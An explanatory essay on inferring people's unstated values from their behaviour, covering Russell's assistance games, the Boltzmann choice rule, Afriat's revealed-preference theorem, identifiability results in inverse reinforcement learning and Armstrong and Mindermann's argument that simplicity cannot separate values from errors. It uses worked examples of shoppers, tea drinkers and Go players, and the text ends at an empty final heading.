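# Inferring the values people act on but do not state

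## Values that people act on and cannot state

People care about some outcomes more than others and constantly act on that ranking, but nobody can write it down in full. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to infer it from what people do. This is hard because behavior also depends on what people know, how far ahead they can think, what they are used to and what mood they are in, so the same act can come from quite different values.

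In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players, lost to Google's program AlphaGo by four games to one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he was pretty sure Lee wanted to win but could not calculate the winning move. An observer who assumed that Lee always plays the move that best serves his aims would have to conclude that he was trying to lose.

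Nobody believes that, but the reasons lie outside the moves. Lee blamed emotion and fatigue, according to Geeks Are Sexy's *Google's Go Victim Says Humanity Not Beaten* (2016). Even "he wanted to win" is incomplete. Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, a second-hand account of his memoir, says he won the fourth game with a move he would not have made against a human, designed to make the program miscalculate. He felt he had cheated, played the fifth game straight and lost it. If the account is right, he cared enough about how he won to give up a method that had just worked, a fact that no record of the five games contains.

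### From preference to record

An ordinary purchase goes through the same stages. Suppose a woman stops at a supermarket on her way home to buy soup. She has three preferences. She would much rather her husband, who has high blood pressure, ate less salt. She cares a little about the price, and somewhat more about getting home before the children are asleep.

She believes that "light" on a label means low in salt, but on this brand it means low in fat. She plans only briefly, comparing the three tins at eye level and ignoring the other forty because comparing them all would take the whole evening. Out of habit, she chooses the one she bought last week. The queue is long, she is tired and cross, and she picks up a chocolate bar she had decided that morning not to buy. She pays for two tins and the bar. The surviving record is a row in the shop's database with two product codes, a price and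 a time.

An analyst who had only that row might infer that she prefers salty soup to unsalted and chocolate to no chocolate. The analyst would be wrong about the soup, and more rows would not help, because she buys the same tin every week on the same mistaken belief. She wanted the chocolate at the till but not at breakfast. Behaviour alone cannot settle which of these counts as her preference and which as her lapse, so someone has to make a normative assumption to decide.

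A historian reading an old barter record is in much the same position as the analyst. Asking the woman would clear up the label, but it might explain less about the habit, since people's reports of their own reasons have limits too.

### What the terms mean

Here, an outcome is a way things can turn out, including everything about it that the person cares about, such as the soup, the salt in it, the price, and when she gets home. Her preference structure is her whole ranking of outcomes, including how strongly she prefers one to another. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the technical version, "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number.

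Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback on what it does, spreads the same idea over time. A reward function gives the number an agent gets at each step, for the state it is in or the action it takes. A value function gives the total future reward the agent can expect from a situation, usually with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

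Here s is the situation, E is the average over what might happen, each r is the reward at one step, and γ, the discount factor, is typically a little below 1. The immediate reward and the value can have opposite signs. If a walk in the rain brings a reward of −1 today and +3 tomorrow, and γ is 0.9, the value of setting out is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. An observer who watched only the first step would see the person choose to get wet but would not see the later benefit.

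A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does, or how likely each action is, in each situation. A planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy. In a chess program, the planner is the search algorithm. In a person, it is everything that turns wants into actions, including habits and errors. An observer watching Lee sees only part of his policy. A reward for winning combined with a planner that has human limits predicts the moves he played, but so does a reward for losing combined with a perfect planner. The post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* makes the general point that behaviour is compatible with any reward function if the observer assumes nothing about the planner.

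Writers in different fields use "value function" for different things. In reinforcement learning it means the expected future reward just defined. Elsewhere it often means only a set of numbers that fits somebody's choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions "can be viewed" (Russell's phrase) as maximising expected utility. The agent need not hold the numbers anywhere. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the pattern its choice model describes can arise from a process that never computes the modelled values.

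Neuroscientists tend to use "value" in a stronger sense, to mean a quantity that the brain physically computes and that an instrument might detect. Evidence for value in one sense is not automatically evidence for it in another. A formula could predict every tin of soup a woman buys even if no neuron encoded the number it calculates. A brain signal could track how much she will enjoy her dinner without reflecting any concern about her husband's blood pressure.

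Russell has used several terms for the same unknown. His 2016 slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, describe inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which computes a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, as learning "a value function by observing another agent's behavior". He calls that function a "succinct explanation" of what the agent is doing, which is the weak, descriptive sense. The same slides sketch a game between a human and a robot in which only the human knows the "value function". What the human knows is called the "reward function" in *If We Succeed* and the "payoff function" in Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

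### Learning preferences from behaviour

Russell wants to recover that unknown because he objects to what he calls the standard model of building AI, in which people write down an objective and a machine optimises it. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to go to the airport, reaching the airport becomes the car's sole purpose, even if the hospital rings on the way to say that the passenger's child is in the emergency room. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his argument that nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function and weight them correctly, or even know what the right ones are.

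People sometimes cannot state a preference because they lack the words for it, and sometimes because they do not know what they would prefer. Stuart Russell has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he does not know which futures with durian in them he would prefer. In Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he adds a more serious case, a sixteen-year-old choosing between coal mining and librarianship with almost no idea of what either is like. The teenager could not find out which they prefer by introspection and would have to try the jobs.

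Russell's alternative, set out in *Human Compatible* (2019), has three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell deliberately replaced the word "values", used in the 2016 slides, with "preferences" in the book. In a passage from the book that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that people take "values" to be about moral dilemmas, whereas he means the technical sense, close to utility, which covers "anything from pizza to paradise".

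Russell interprets "behaviour" very broadly, to include choices, failures to act, commands, the things people make, the institutions they live under, and everything anyone has ever written. A request is also behaviour. Someone who asks for coffee reveals that, on the whole, they would rather have coffee than not, but they don't want a machine to cross 300 miles of desert to get it. He calls such a request a "little local manifestation" of a much larger preference structure.

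The assistance game formalises the problem of inferring what a person values from what they do. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have, revises those probabilities as it watches, and tries to maximise the human's reward without knowing exactly what that is. The person knows about the robot and may teach it, for instance by pointing out a pit to avoid, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the person acts as if nobody were watching. The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot has misjudged what they want.

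All this depends on inferring preferences from behaviour, which Russell acknowledges is not simple. He said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that the connection is "mediated by our whole cognitive structure". People cannot calculate the best action even when they try, as Lee could not. They are also short-sighted and weak-willed, and they lose their tempers and regret it. Edge's *Humans* gives a collective example. Nobody has found a cure for cancer, and a much cleverer machine should attribute that to people's limited intelligence rather than to a lack of interest.

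Russell responds to the worry that all this leaves preferences out of reach with an assumption he calls minimal rationality. He assumes that when a choice is obvious, people generally make the obvious choice. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money, and an observer can begin with such cases and work towards harder ones. This is a sensible start, but it helps most with preferences that were never much in doubt. It helps less with a shopper who doesn't know herself whether she would trade ten minutes of her evening for less salt in her husband's soup.

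People rarely notice what Russell considers their biggest deviation from rationality. In principle, a person has to decide at every moment which signals to send to some 600 muscles for the rest of their life. Nobody can solve that problem, so people commit to something large, then to a part of it, then to a part of that, choosing among a handful of options at each level. Russell points out that when he writes an essay, he decides to write the introduction and chooses the words later, instead of considering every possible sequence of words. He inherited many of the larger units of action, such as getting a PhD or emailing someone, from his culture.

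A choice is therefore evidence mainly about the options the person considered. Russell had agreed to do the podcast interview, and while he talked he wasn't considering trading stocks on his phone or protesting in the street. An observer who counted everything physically possible as an option would wrongly infer that he ranked the conversation above all of it. The observer can reasonably ask why he answered a question one way and not another. Similarly, the shopper's choice shows that she ranked the soup she took above the other two at eye level, as she understood them, but it reveals very little about how she would rank the forty tins she never looked at.

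The proposal also assumes that a person has a preference structure for the machine to find, a difficulty that no account of errors would remove. Russell calls the gap between actual humans and an idealised human with stable, consistent preferences probably the hardest conceptual part of his research programme. What a person wants for tomorrow can change by the time tomorrow comes, and it is unclear whether the machine should serve the earlier self or the later one.

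### The Boltzmann choice rule

To infer anything from imperfect choices, an observer needs a model of the imperfection. The most common one is the Boltzmann choice rule, or softmax, under which better options are more likely but never certain. A person picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b))

where u is the utility of an option, the sum runs over all the options b that are open to the person (a among them), and β is a number from zero upwards that measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the best option becomes nearly certain. With two options the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in utility.

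Suppose a shopper values an accurately labelled low-salt tin 1 unit more than a salty one. She takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. If the gap in value is instead 3 units and β is 1, she also takes it 95% of the time. The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap, so no number of purchases can distinguish a shopper who cares a little and chooses carefully from one who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly.

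Researchers usually choose a value for β instead of estimating it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods for training chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, notes that the common model in effect sets β to 1, and that estimating β requires already knowing the reward function. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a way to meet this requirement, in which researchers assign people a goal, ask them to give feedback as if the goal were their own, and find the β that best fits that feedback. This works if people are as careful with an assigned goal as with their own, which may well be false.

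β also governs how much an observer should conclude from a single act. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour, from demonstrations to switching a robot off, as Boltzmann choices, and use Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the reward. Take an observer who thinks it equally likely that the shopper prefers low-salt soup by 1 unit or salty soup by 1 unit, and who then sees her take a salty tin. At β = 1 the probability that she prefers salt rises from 50% to 73%; at β = 3 it rises to 95%. As β goes to infinity the choice turns into a hard constraint, under which nothing she passed over can be better than what she took. That is the reading on which Lee Sedol wanted to lose.

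Principled arguments support the formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the distribution that assumes the least about a person who settles, on average, for a result within some fixed distance of the best. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it for artificial agents from a short list of axioms. Under the central axiom, the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on what else is available. Pitis accepts that this fails when options resemble one another. Suppose a shopper likes tomato and leek soup equally and buys each half the time. If the shop adds the same tomato soup under a second label, the formula gives each of the three tins a third of purchases, so leek's share falls from a half. A shopper who ignores labels would still buy leek half the time.

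The sum in the denominator causes a related problem because the observer has to know which options the person was choosing among. Jeon and colleagues warn that an unobserved set of options is easy to get wrong, which makes the inferences worse. Russell's hierarchy of commitments explains why observers must often get it wrong.

The rule in its plain form also takes no account of difficulty. Suppose the utility of a Go move is the result it leads to under best play. A move that throws away a won game then loses the same amount of utility whether the winning move was obvious or required reading forty moves ahead, so with a single β the two blunders are equally likely. A β low enough to make Lee's losing moves unsurprising would also imply that he misses wins any amateur would see. Russell's minimal rationality amounts to using a higher β when the decision is easy.

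Habit and false belief are worse because their effects do not average out. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* handles habit by giving the previous action a bonus separate from its value. Accounting for a false belief requires modelling what the person thinks is in the tin. Without that, at β = 1, each salty tin multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers salt by about 2.7. After she has misread the same label for five weeks, the odds are 148 to 1 that she prefers salt, although she does not.

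## What choices would reveal if people chose without error

Even if people never made mistakes, such as misreading a label or giving in to chocolate at the till, an observer could not recover everything they care about from their choices. Economists and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely what would stay hidden.

### Shopping without contradiction

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases alone, without guessing what goes on in their heads. He relied on revealed preference, the inference that a person prefers what she chose to the other options she had. He required that these inferences never contradict each other. If a woman buys one basket when she could have afforded a second, she must not, on another day, buy the second when she could have afforded the first.

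With three or more goods, a shopper can pass that test and still go round in a circle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 covers circles of any length. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets it out for a shopper who buys basket x₁ at prices p₁, basket x₂ at prices p₂ and so on, where p·x is the cost of a basket. If x₂ would have cost no more than x₁ on the day she bought x₁, she has revealed that x₁ is at least as good as x₂. Whenever a chain of such links runs from x₁ to xₙ, her choices are consistent only if

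pₙ·x₁ ≥ pₙ·xₙ

In words, x₁ must not have cost less than xₙ on the day she bought xₙ. If it had, she would have turned down x₁ when she could have bought it with money to spare, which contradicts the chain.

Afriat proved that when a finite set of purchases meets this condition, some utility function that rises with every good makes each basket at least as good as anything else she could have afforded. When the purchases violate it, no such function exists. He also showed how to build one. The observer looks for a number uₖ and a positive weight wₖ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases j and k

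uⱼ ≤ uₖ + wₖ(pₖ·xⱼ − pₖ·xₖ)

and then scores any basket x by the smallest of the values uₖ + wₖ(pₖ·x − pₖ·xₖ).

Take a shopper who buys only soup and bread, and write (4,1) for four tins and one loaf. The two baskets below have these costs:

| Prices (soup, bread) | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 6 | 9 |
| (2,1) | 9 | 6 |

Suppose she buys (4,1) at the first prices and (1,4) at the second. Each time she spends 6, and the other basket would have cost 9. She could not have afforded the other basket either time, so her choices are consistent. With both u's set to 6 and both weights to 1, Afriat's recipe gives a basket of a tins and b loaves the score min(a + 2b, 2a + b). Both of her baskets score 6.

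But min(a + 2b, 2a + b + 2) fits just as well, and it gives (1,4) a score of 8 and (4,1) a score of 6. Its mirror image, min(a + 2b + 2, 2a + b), also fits and reverses the ranking. An observer who knows both purchases and trusts her choices completely still can't tell which basket she would take if offered either one free.

More purchases would narrow this down, but they would never show how strongly she prefers one basket to another. Any scores that rank the baskets in the same order predict the same purchases, which is why Krishnamurthy recommends reporting the whole set of utility functions that fit and considers a single best estimate of little use. Choices between gambles could show how strong her preference is, since the risk she will take to get the better basket measures how much more she wants it, but ordinary shopping records contain few such choices.

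Suppose she swaps the purchases. At prices (1,2) she buys (1,4) for 9 when (4,1) costs 6, and at prices (2,1) she buys (4,1) for 9 when (1,4) costs 6. On the first day she could have bought (4,1) and spent the remaining 3 on more food, so if more is better, she must strictly prefer (1,4). By the same reasoning, her choice on the second day means she strictly prefers (4,1). No utility function that rises with both goods fits both choices.

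Afriat later proposed an efficiency index for grading such failures. For a fraction e between 0 and 1, a basket counts as turned down only if it cost no more than e times what she spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear, so the consistent shopper scores 1. Here she spent 9 each time, and each basket she rejected cost 6. For any e above 2/3, both rejections count and she contradicts herself. At e = 2/3, the reduced budget is exactly 6, so neither rejected basket leaves money over, and the observer can treat the two baskets as equally good. Her index is therefore 2/3, which economists usually take to mean that she wastes up to a third of her money.

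A score of 1 is weaker evidence than it seems. The shopper with the consistent record never faced a choice that could have exposed an inconsistency. The index also measures inconsistency rather than error, so the buyer of "light" soup, who shops sensibly on a false belief, can score 1 too. Krishnamurthy applies the test to radar systems, with a drone's manoeuvres in place of prices and the radar's responses in place of baskets. The observer checks whether the radar behaves like a utility maximiser. A radar that passes has a utility function only in the descriptive sense. He also considers how an engineer might design a radar to conceal its utility function. The inference can therefore fail when the chooser takes the observer into account.

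### Choices that lead to other choices

People choose many things, like the walk in the rain, for what they lead to. Computer scientists model such situations as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states a person can be in, the actions open to her in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, a reward and a discount factor γ. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal.

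They gave an exact answer for rewards that depend only on the state. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the person follows her policy, and let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and I for the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

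in every state. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who keeps to the policy. Songhwai Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the fact that an optimal action maximises the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. The reward now depends only on where she is, so it is the same whatever she does and drops out. What remains is a comparison of destinations, in which her action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

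If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any policy, since a person who cared about nothing could not make a mistake. Afriat avoided this by assuming that more of every good is better, but there is no obvious equivalent for states like "at the office" or "on the bus".

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among all the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a review that connects economists' and computer scientists' work on sequential choice, reports a 2007 result that this rule amounts to assuming in advance that most rewards are close to zero. That assumption may be true, but the observer did not learn it from the behaviour.

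### Two stories about a trip to the shop

Zero reward is easy to rule out, but a less obvious ambiguity produces wrong rewards that look reasonable. These come from assigning each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move.

A woman can be at the office, at the shop or at home, and once home she stays there with no further reward. From the office she can go straight home or to the shop. From the shop she can take her soup home or go back to the office. γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 at the shop and 0 at the office and at home. In the table, "total" means the reward for a move plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards.

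| Move | Reward | Total | Reward with potential | Total with potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office to home | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Office to shop | −1 | 3.5 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Shop to home | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Shop to office | 0 | 3.15 | −10 | −6.85 |

With either reward, she goes to the shop and then home. The gap between her two options is also the same under both, at 0.5 in the office and 1.85 in the shop. Yet one reward describes a woman who finds the detour a slight nuisance and is glad to bring home soup, while the other describes a woman who is delighted to set off for the shop and hates leaving it.

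The trick works because the added terms cancel. Going to the shop brings a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving it brings a penalty of 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9 when valued from the office. Whatever route she takes, the added terms sum to minus the potential of her starting state, so they never favour one route over another.

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell published this result in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They were interested in reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning program extra rewards as hints, and wanted hints that would not change what the program ended up doing. They also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can make the optimal policy suboptimal in some environment. An observer faces more ambiguity in one particular environment, because more changes leave the optimal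 policies there unaltered. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) characterise all such changes for a given task.

The example shows some of the extra ambiguity. If the woman never errs, she would make the same two moves every evening for any soup-delivery reward above about 4.4, so error-free choices show which option is better but not by how much.

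### How lapses help, and how far

The observer would learn more about her values if she sometimes took the worse option in a predictable way. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study an agent who maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied. She follows the Boltzmann choice rule, applied to total values, and the observer knows her β and her discount factor. If she skips the shop one evening in four, the observer can use that frequency to calculate the difference in total value between her options.

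It does not remove the ambiguity about the potential. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can assign any value v(s) he likes to each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed behaviour:

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is how often she takes action a in state s, and E averages over the next state s′. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With three states and two actions in each, there are six rewards to find. The frequencies in each state sum to one, so her behaviour gives only three independent numbers, and one unknown is left over for each state.

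The simplest explanation sets every v to zero. If she goes to the shop on three evenings in four and β is 1, the reward for going is log 0.75, or −0.29, and the reward for heading straight home is log 0.25, or −1.39. These rewards reproduce her behaviour perfectly, but they also imply that she doesn't care what happens after she leaves the office and only likes setting off for the shop a little more than heading home. Rawat and Rust use this "trivial estimator" to show that a perfect fit to past choices is no evidence that the reward is right. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly treat the person as short-sighted in this way.

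### Watching the same person in two settings

The observer can't separate immediate rewards from later ones because the woman's choices depend only on their combined value. Changing how the two combine can help him distinguish them. Suppose she becomes more impatient, so that her γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but her rewards stay the same. If she was going to the shop for the soup, the detour is now worth −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5, less than the 3 she gets by going home, so she stops making it. If she was going for the trip itself, the detour is worth 8 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5.5, so she keeps making it. The two explanations now predict opposite choices, whereas at γ = 0.9 he could not have told them apart however many evenings he watched.

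A change in the environment can also distinguish the two women. If a diversion sends everyone who sets off for the shop straight home without soup, the first woman gives up and the second still sets off.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result that an observer can identify a reward, up to a constant added everywhere, by seeing behavior under two discount factors or in two environments that differ enough. They differ enough if any shift of reward between present and future, other than a constant one, would change behavior in at least one of the two settings. The added constant doesn't affect choices because it raises the value of every action equally. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive conditions for two and three observed experts, including two in the same environment who differ only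 in their discount factors.

People who meet the theorem's conditions are hard to find. An observer cannot adjust one person's patience, and using two people who differ in patience means assuming that they want the same things, which is a large part of what the observer hoped to find out. Changes of environment are easier to find, since roads close and prices rise. But Cao and colleagues warn that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the measured frequencies can become large errors in the inferred reward. This seriously limits the method in practice, because the changes that occur naturally in most people's lives are small.

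An experimenter who could choose the settings would do much better. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity from how a reward is written down, which they consider superficial, from ambiguity from having seen too few environments. They give a procedure for an observer who can place the agent in any environment. The number of environments needed to find a reward over d states to within an error ε grows only as log(d/ε), so each tenfold gain in precision requires a fixed number of extra environments. This is practical for a robot in a simulator, but doing it with a person would require changing the consequences of her actions at will.

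Deadlines are another source of variation, because a person's choices change as time runs out even if her tastes do not. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes identify a reward that stays the same from step to step using only one environment, if the horizon is fixed and the reward at the end is known. The person must have enough different routes through the states. In their three-state example, she can go from A to B or C, from C only to B, and from B only back to A, which gives her one loop of two steps and one of three. A horizon of seven is then long enough. If every loop had an even length, she would alternate between two groups of states, and the observer could add a bonus to the reward in one group and subtract a matching amount in the other without changing her choices.

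The ambiguity matters most to an observer who wants to predict behaviour in a new setting. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant". One program learned to walk by imitating demonstrations, but the reward it learned depended on how the original body moved, and it failed completely when the experimenters disabled two legs. A second method fitted the potential as a separate term and kept only the remainder as the reward. Training on that reward produced a new crawling gait. The second method is guaranteed to work only when the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone. A shopper who cares about the price of soup does not meet these conditions.

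### Bus engines and the economists' version

Economists had studied the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice, where someone who looks ahead chooses repeatedly among a few options. In 1987 John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and regularly decided which buses needed a new engine. Replacing an engine cost money immediately, but waiting risked a breakdown. Rust used the record of what Zurcher did at each mileage to try to infer how he weighed the two.

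A strict maximiser who looked only at mileage would treat all buses with the same mileage alike, but Zurcher did not. Rust assumed that Zurcher chose perfectly but also considered things missing from the data, which might include how rough an engine sounded. If these hidden considerations follow the extreme value distribution, which is bell-shaped, and are independent from one month to the next, Zurcher's choice frequencies follow the Boltzmann rule.

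The same formula can therefore describe a person who makes mistakes, a person who likes variety or a person who knows something the observer does not. Rawat and Rust favour the last reading and see no clear reason why anyone would care about variety for its own sake. Choice frequencies alone cannot show which description is correct. When Zurcher keeps an old engine running, he may have made a mistake, or he may have learned something by listening to it. Someone who wanted to help him would correct him only if he had made a mistake.

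In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out what an economist must know in advance to recover the rewards in such a model. As Rawat and Rust explain, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice frequencies gives the difference in total value between two actions, but not the total value of either. The economist must therefore supply the discount factor, the person's beliefs about what follows from each action, the distribution of the hidden considerations, and the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. The anchors fix the total values, and subtracting the discounted value of the future from each total gives the remaining rewards. One anchor per state supplies exactly the one unknown per state that Cao and colleagues found.

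The model matches past behaviour perfectly whichever anchor the economist picks, so the fit cannot reveal a wrong one. Only the inferred rewards and some predictions change. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read serialised fiction one paid chapter at a time. Readers can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. Even this natural anchor assumes that giving up at a cliffhanger feels the same as giving up after a dull chapter.

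Inferring values from choices also requires an assumption about beliefs. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. The buyer of "light" soup violates this assumption. When the reward is known, however, the observer can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025), who could safely assume that a server, like Lee Sedol, wants to win the game. They found that the players' serves were not the best available and inferred that the players had distorted beliefs about which serves worked.

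The method can predict well despite all these assumptions. Rawat and Rust point to Todd and Wolpin (2006), who fitted a model to families in the control group of a field experiment and used it to predict accurately how behaviour changed in the treatment group. That is much harder than matching past choices. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2021 result by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward that fits the observed choices. An economist can therefore sometimes answer a policy question without knowing exactly what people want, but judging what is good for people usually requires knowing the reward itself.

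### The planner the observer already knows

All of these results assume that the observer already knows the planner, meaning how the person turns rewards into actions. Afriat assumes that the shopper maximises, and Ng and Russell assume the same of their agent. Cao and colleagues give the observer β, γ and the exact form of the agent's randomness. Rust assumed that Zurcher planned optimally and held accurate beliefs. Extra environments help only because the observer knows how the person would act on the same reward in each one. The theorems don't cover an observer who also has to learn the planner.

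Rawat and Rust acknowledge the weakness and note that there is "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people who are not perfect optimisers.

Inferring values from choices also involves assuming how people discount delayed rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists six earlier analyses of what behaviour can identify, including those of Ng and Russell and of Cao and colleagues, all of which assume exponential discounting. This means that each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor, so a person who decides at breakfast not to buy chocolate, and learns nothing new during the day, will not buy it in the evening either. Because the woman in the supermarket did buy it, an observer who assumes exponential discounting has to conclude that she wanted the chocolate all along,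 or that something he did not see changed during the day.

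## Why choices fit many values when the reasoning is unknown

An observer who is wrong about the woman's patience will also be wrong about her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if he assumes nothing about how she thinks, he cannot work out both her reasoning and her values from her behaviour, however much of it he sees.

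### Three ways to choose tea

Suppose a man chooses tea whenever someone offers him tea or coffee. The natural explanation is that he prefers tea and picks the drink he prefers. But he could also prefer coffee and always pick the drink he likes less, or care about neither and say "tea" out of habit.

| How he chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | He takes | A helpful host brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
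| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Picks the lowest reward | 0 | 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Says "tea" out of habit | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

These explanations all fit the same past and future choices, so offering him another drink cannot show which is right. They differ only in what would please him. A polite guest who always leaves the bigger slice of cake for someone else does something like picking the lowest reward during a dinner, even though doing so sounds absurd.

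To make the argument general, Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage. He knows exactly how the environment works, and he knows the person's whole policy π, so he can already predict what she would do in every situation and more watching would teach him nothing. He has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that

p(R) = π

Any reward function fits π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. This is the whole proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, and it means that behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Extra environments help an observer who knows the planner, but they don't help here, because a planner that ignores the reward can produce any behaviour in any environment.

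Reversing both the planner and the reward gives another pair that fits the same behaviour. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p does with the negative of that reward. If p and R fit the behaviour, then so do −p and −R, because the two reversals cancel out. For example, reversing the man who likes tea and picks it gives the man who likes coffee and picks what he likes less.

### Why the simplest explanation is no guide

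Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler theory, does not help an observer choose among the planners and rewards that fit a person's choices. Scientists face a similar problem all the time, since many theories fit the same observations, and they mostly ignore it. For example, the theory that gravity holds and the theory that gravity holds until next Tuesday both fit every observation so far, and people believe the first because it is simpler.

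Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a description of the thing. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour π are enough to compute it, since applying the planner to the reward produces π. So no fitting pair can have a description much shorter than the shortest description of π.

Some silly pairs come close to that minimum. One has a planner that always outputs π and a reward of zero for everything. Another has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A third reverses this, with a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward and a reward of −1 for whatever the person does. Each needs only a few lines of code beyond π. For the man at the tea table, they correspond to the habit, the liking for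 tea and the perverse liking for coffee, respectively.

They are much worse for the woman in the supermarket. If her reward is zero everywhere, nothing a helper could do matters to her. If she gets 1 for everything she does, she wanted the mislabelled soup, the chocolate and the long queue, and has never made a mistake. If she gets −1 for everything she does, she always did the worst thing she could.

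On a sensible account, she wants less salt, misread a label and gave in at the till. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account has to be longer than the silly ones because it must include how much of her behaviour is error, which π does not contain. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a judgement. In an experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of this effect on her and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

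People also disagree about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's mistakes therefore contains information about whoever wrote it. This is good evidence, though not proof, that sensible accounts are long, and Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim as a conjecture.

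The result about reversal does not depend on the conjecture. The exact opposite of the right account is only a couple of minus signs longer, however long the right account is, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what the woman wants from what she most wants to avoid.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the right account of human beings is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring that the language can briefly express a few basic operations, such as negating a function or finding its maximum, as any ordinary language can. They also considered penalising explanations that take long to run, but this would barely affect the habit explanation, which runs about as fast as π.

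### What a wrong guess could cost

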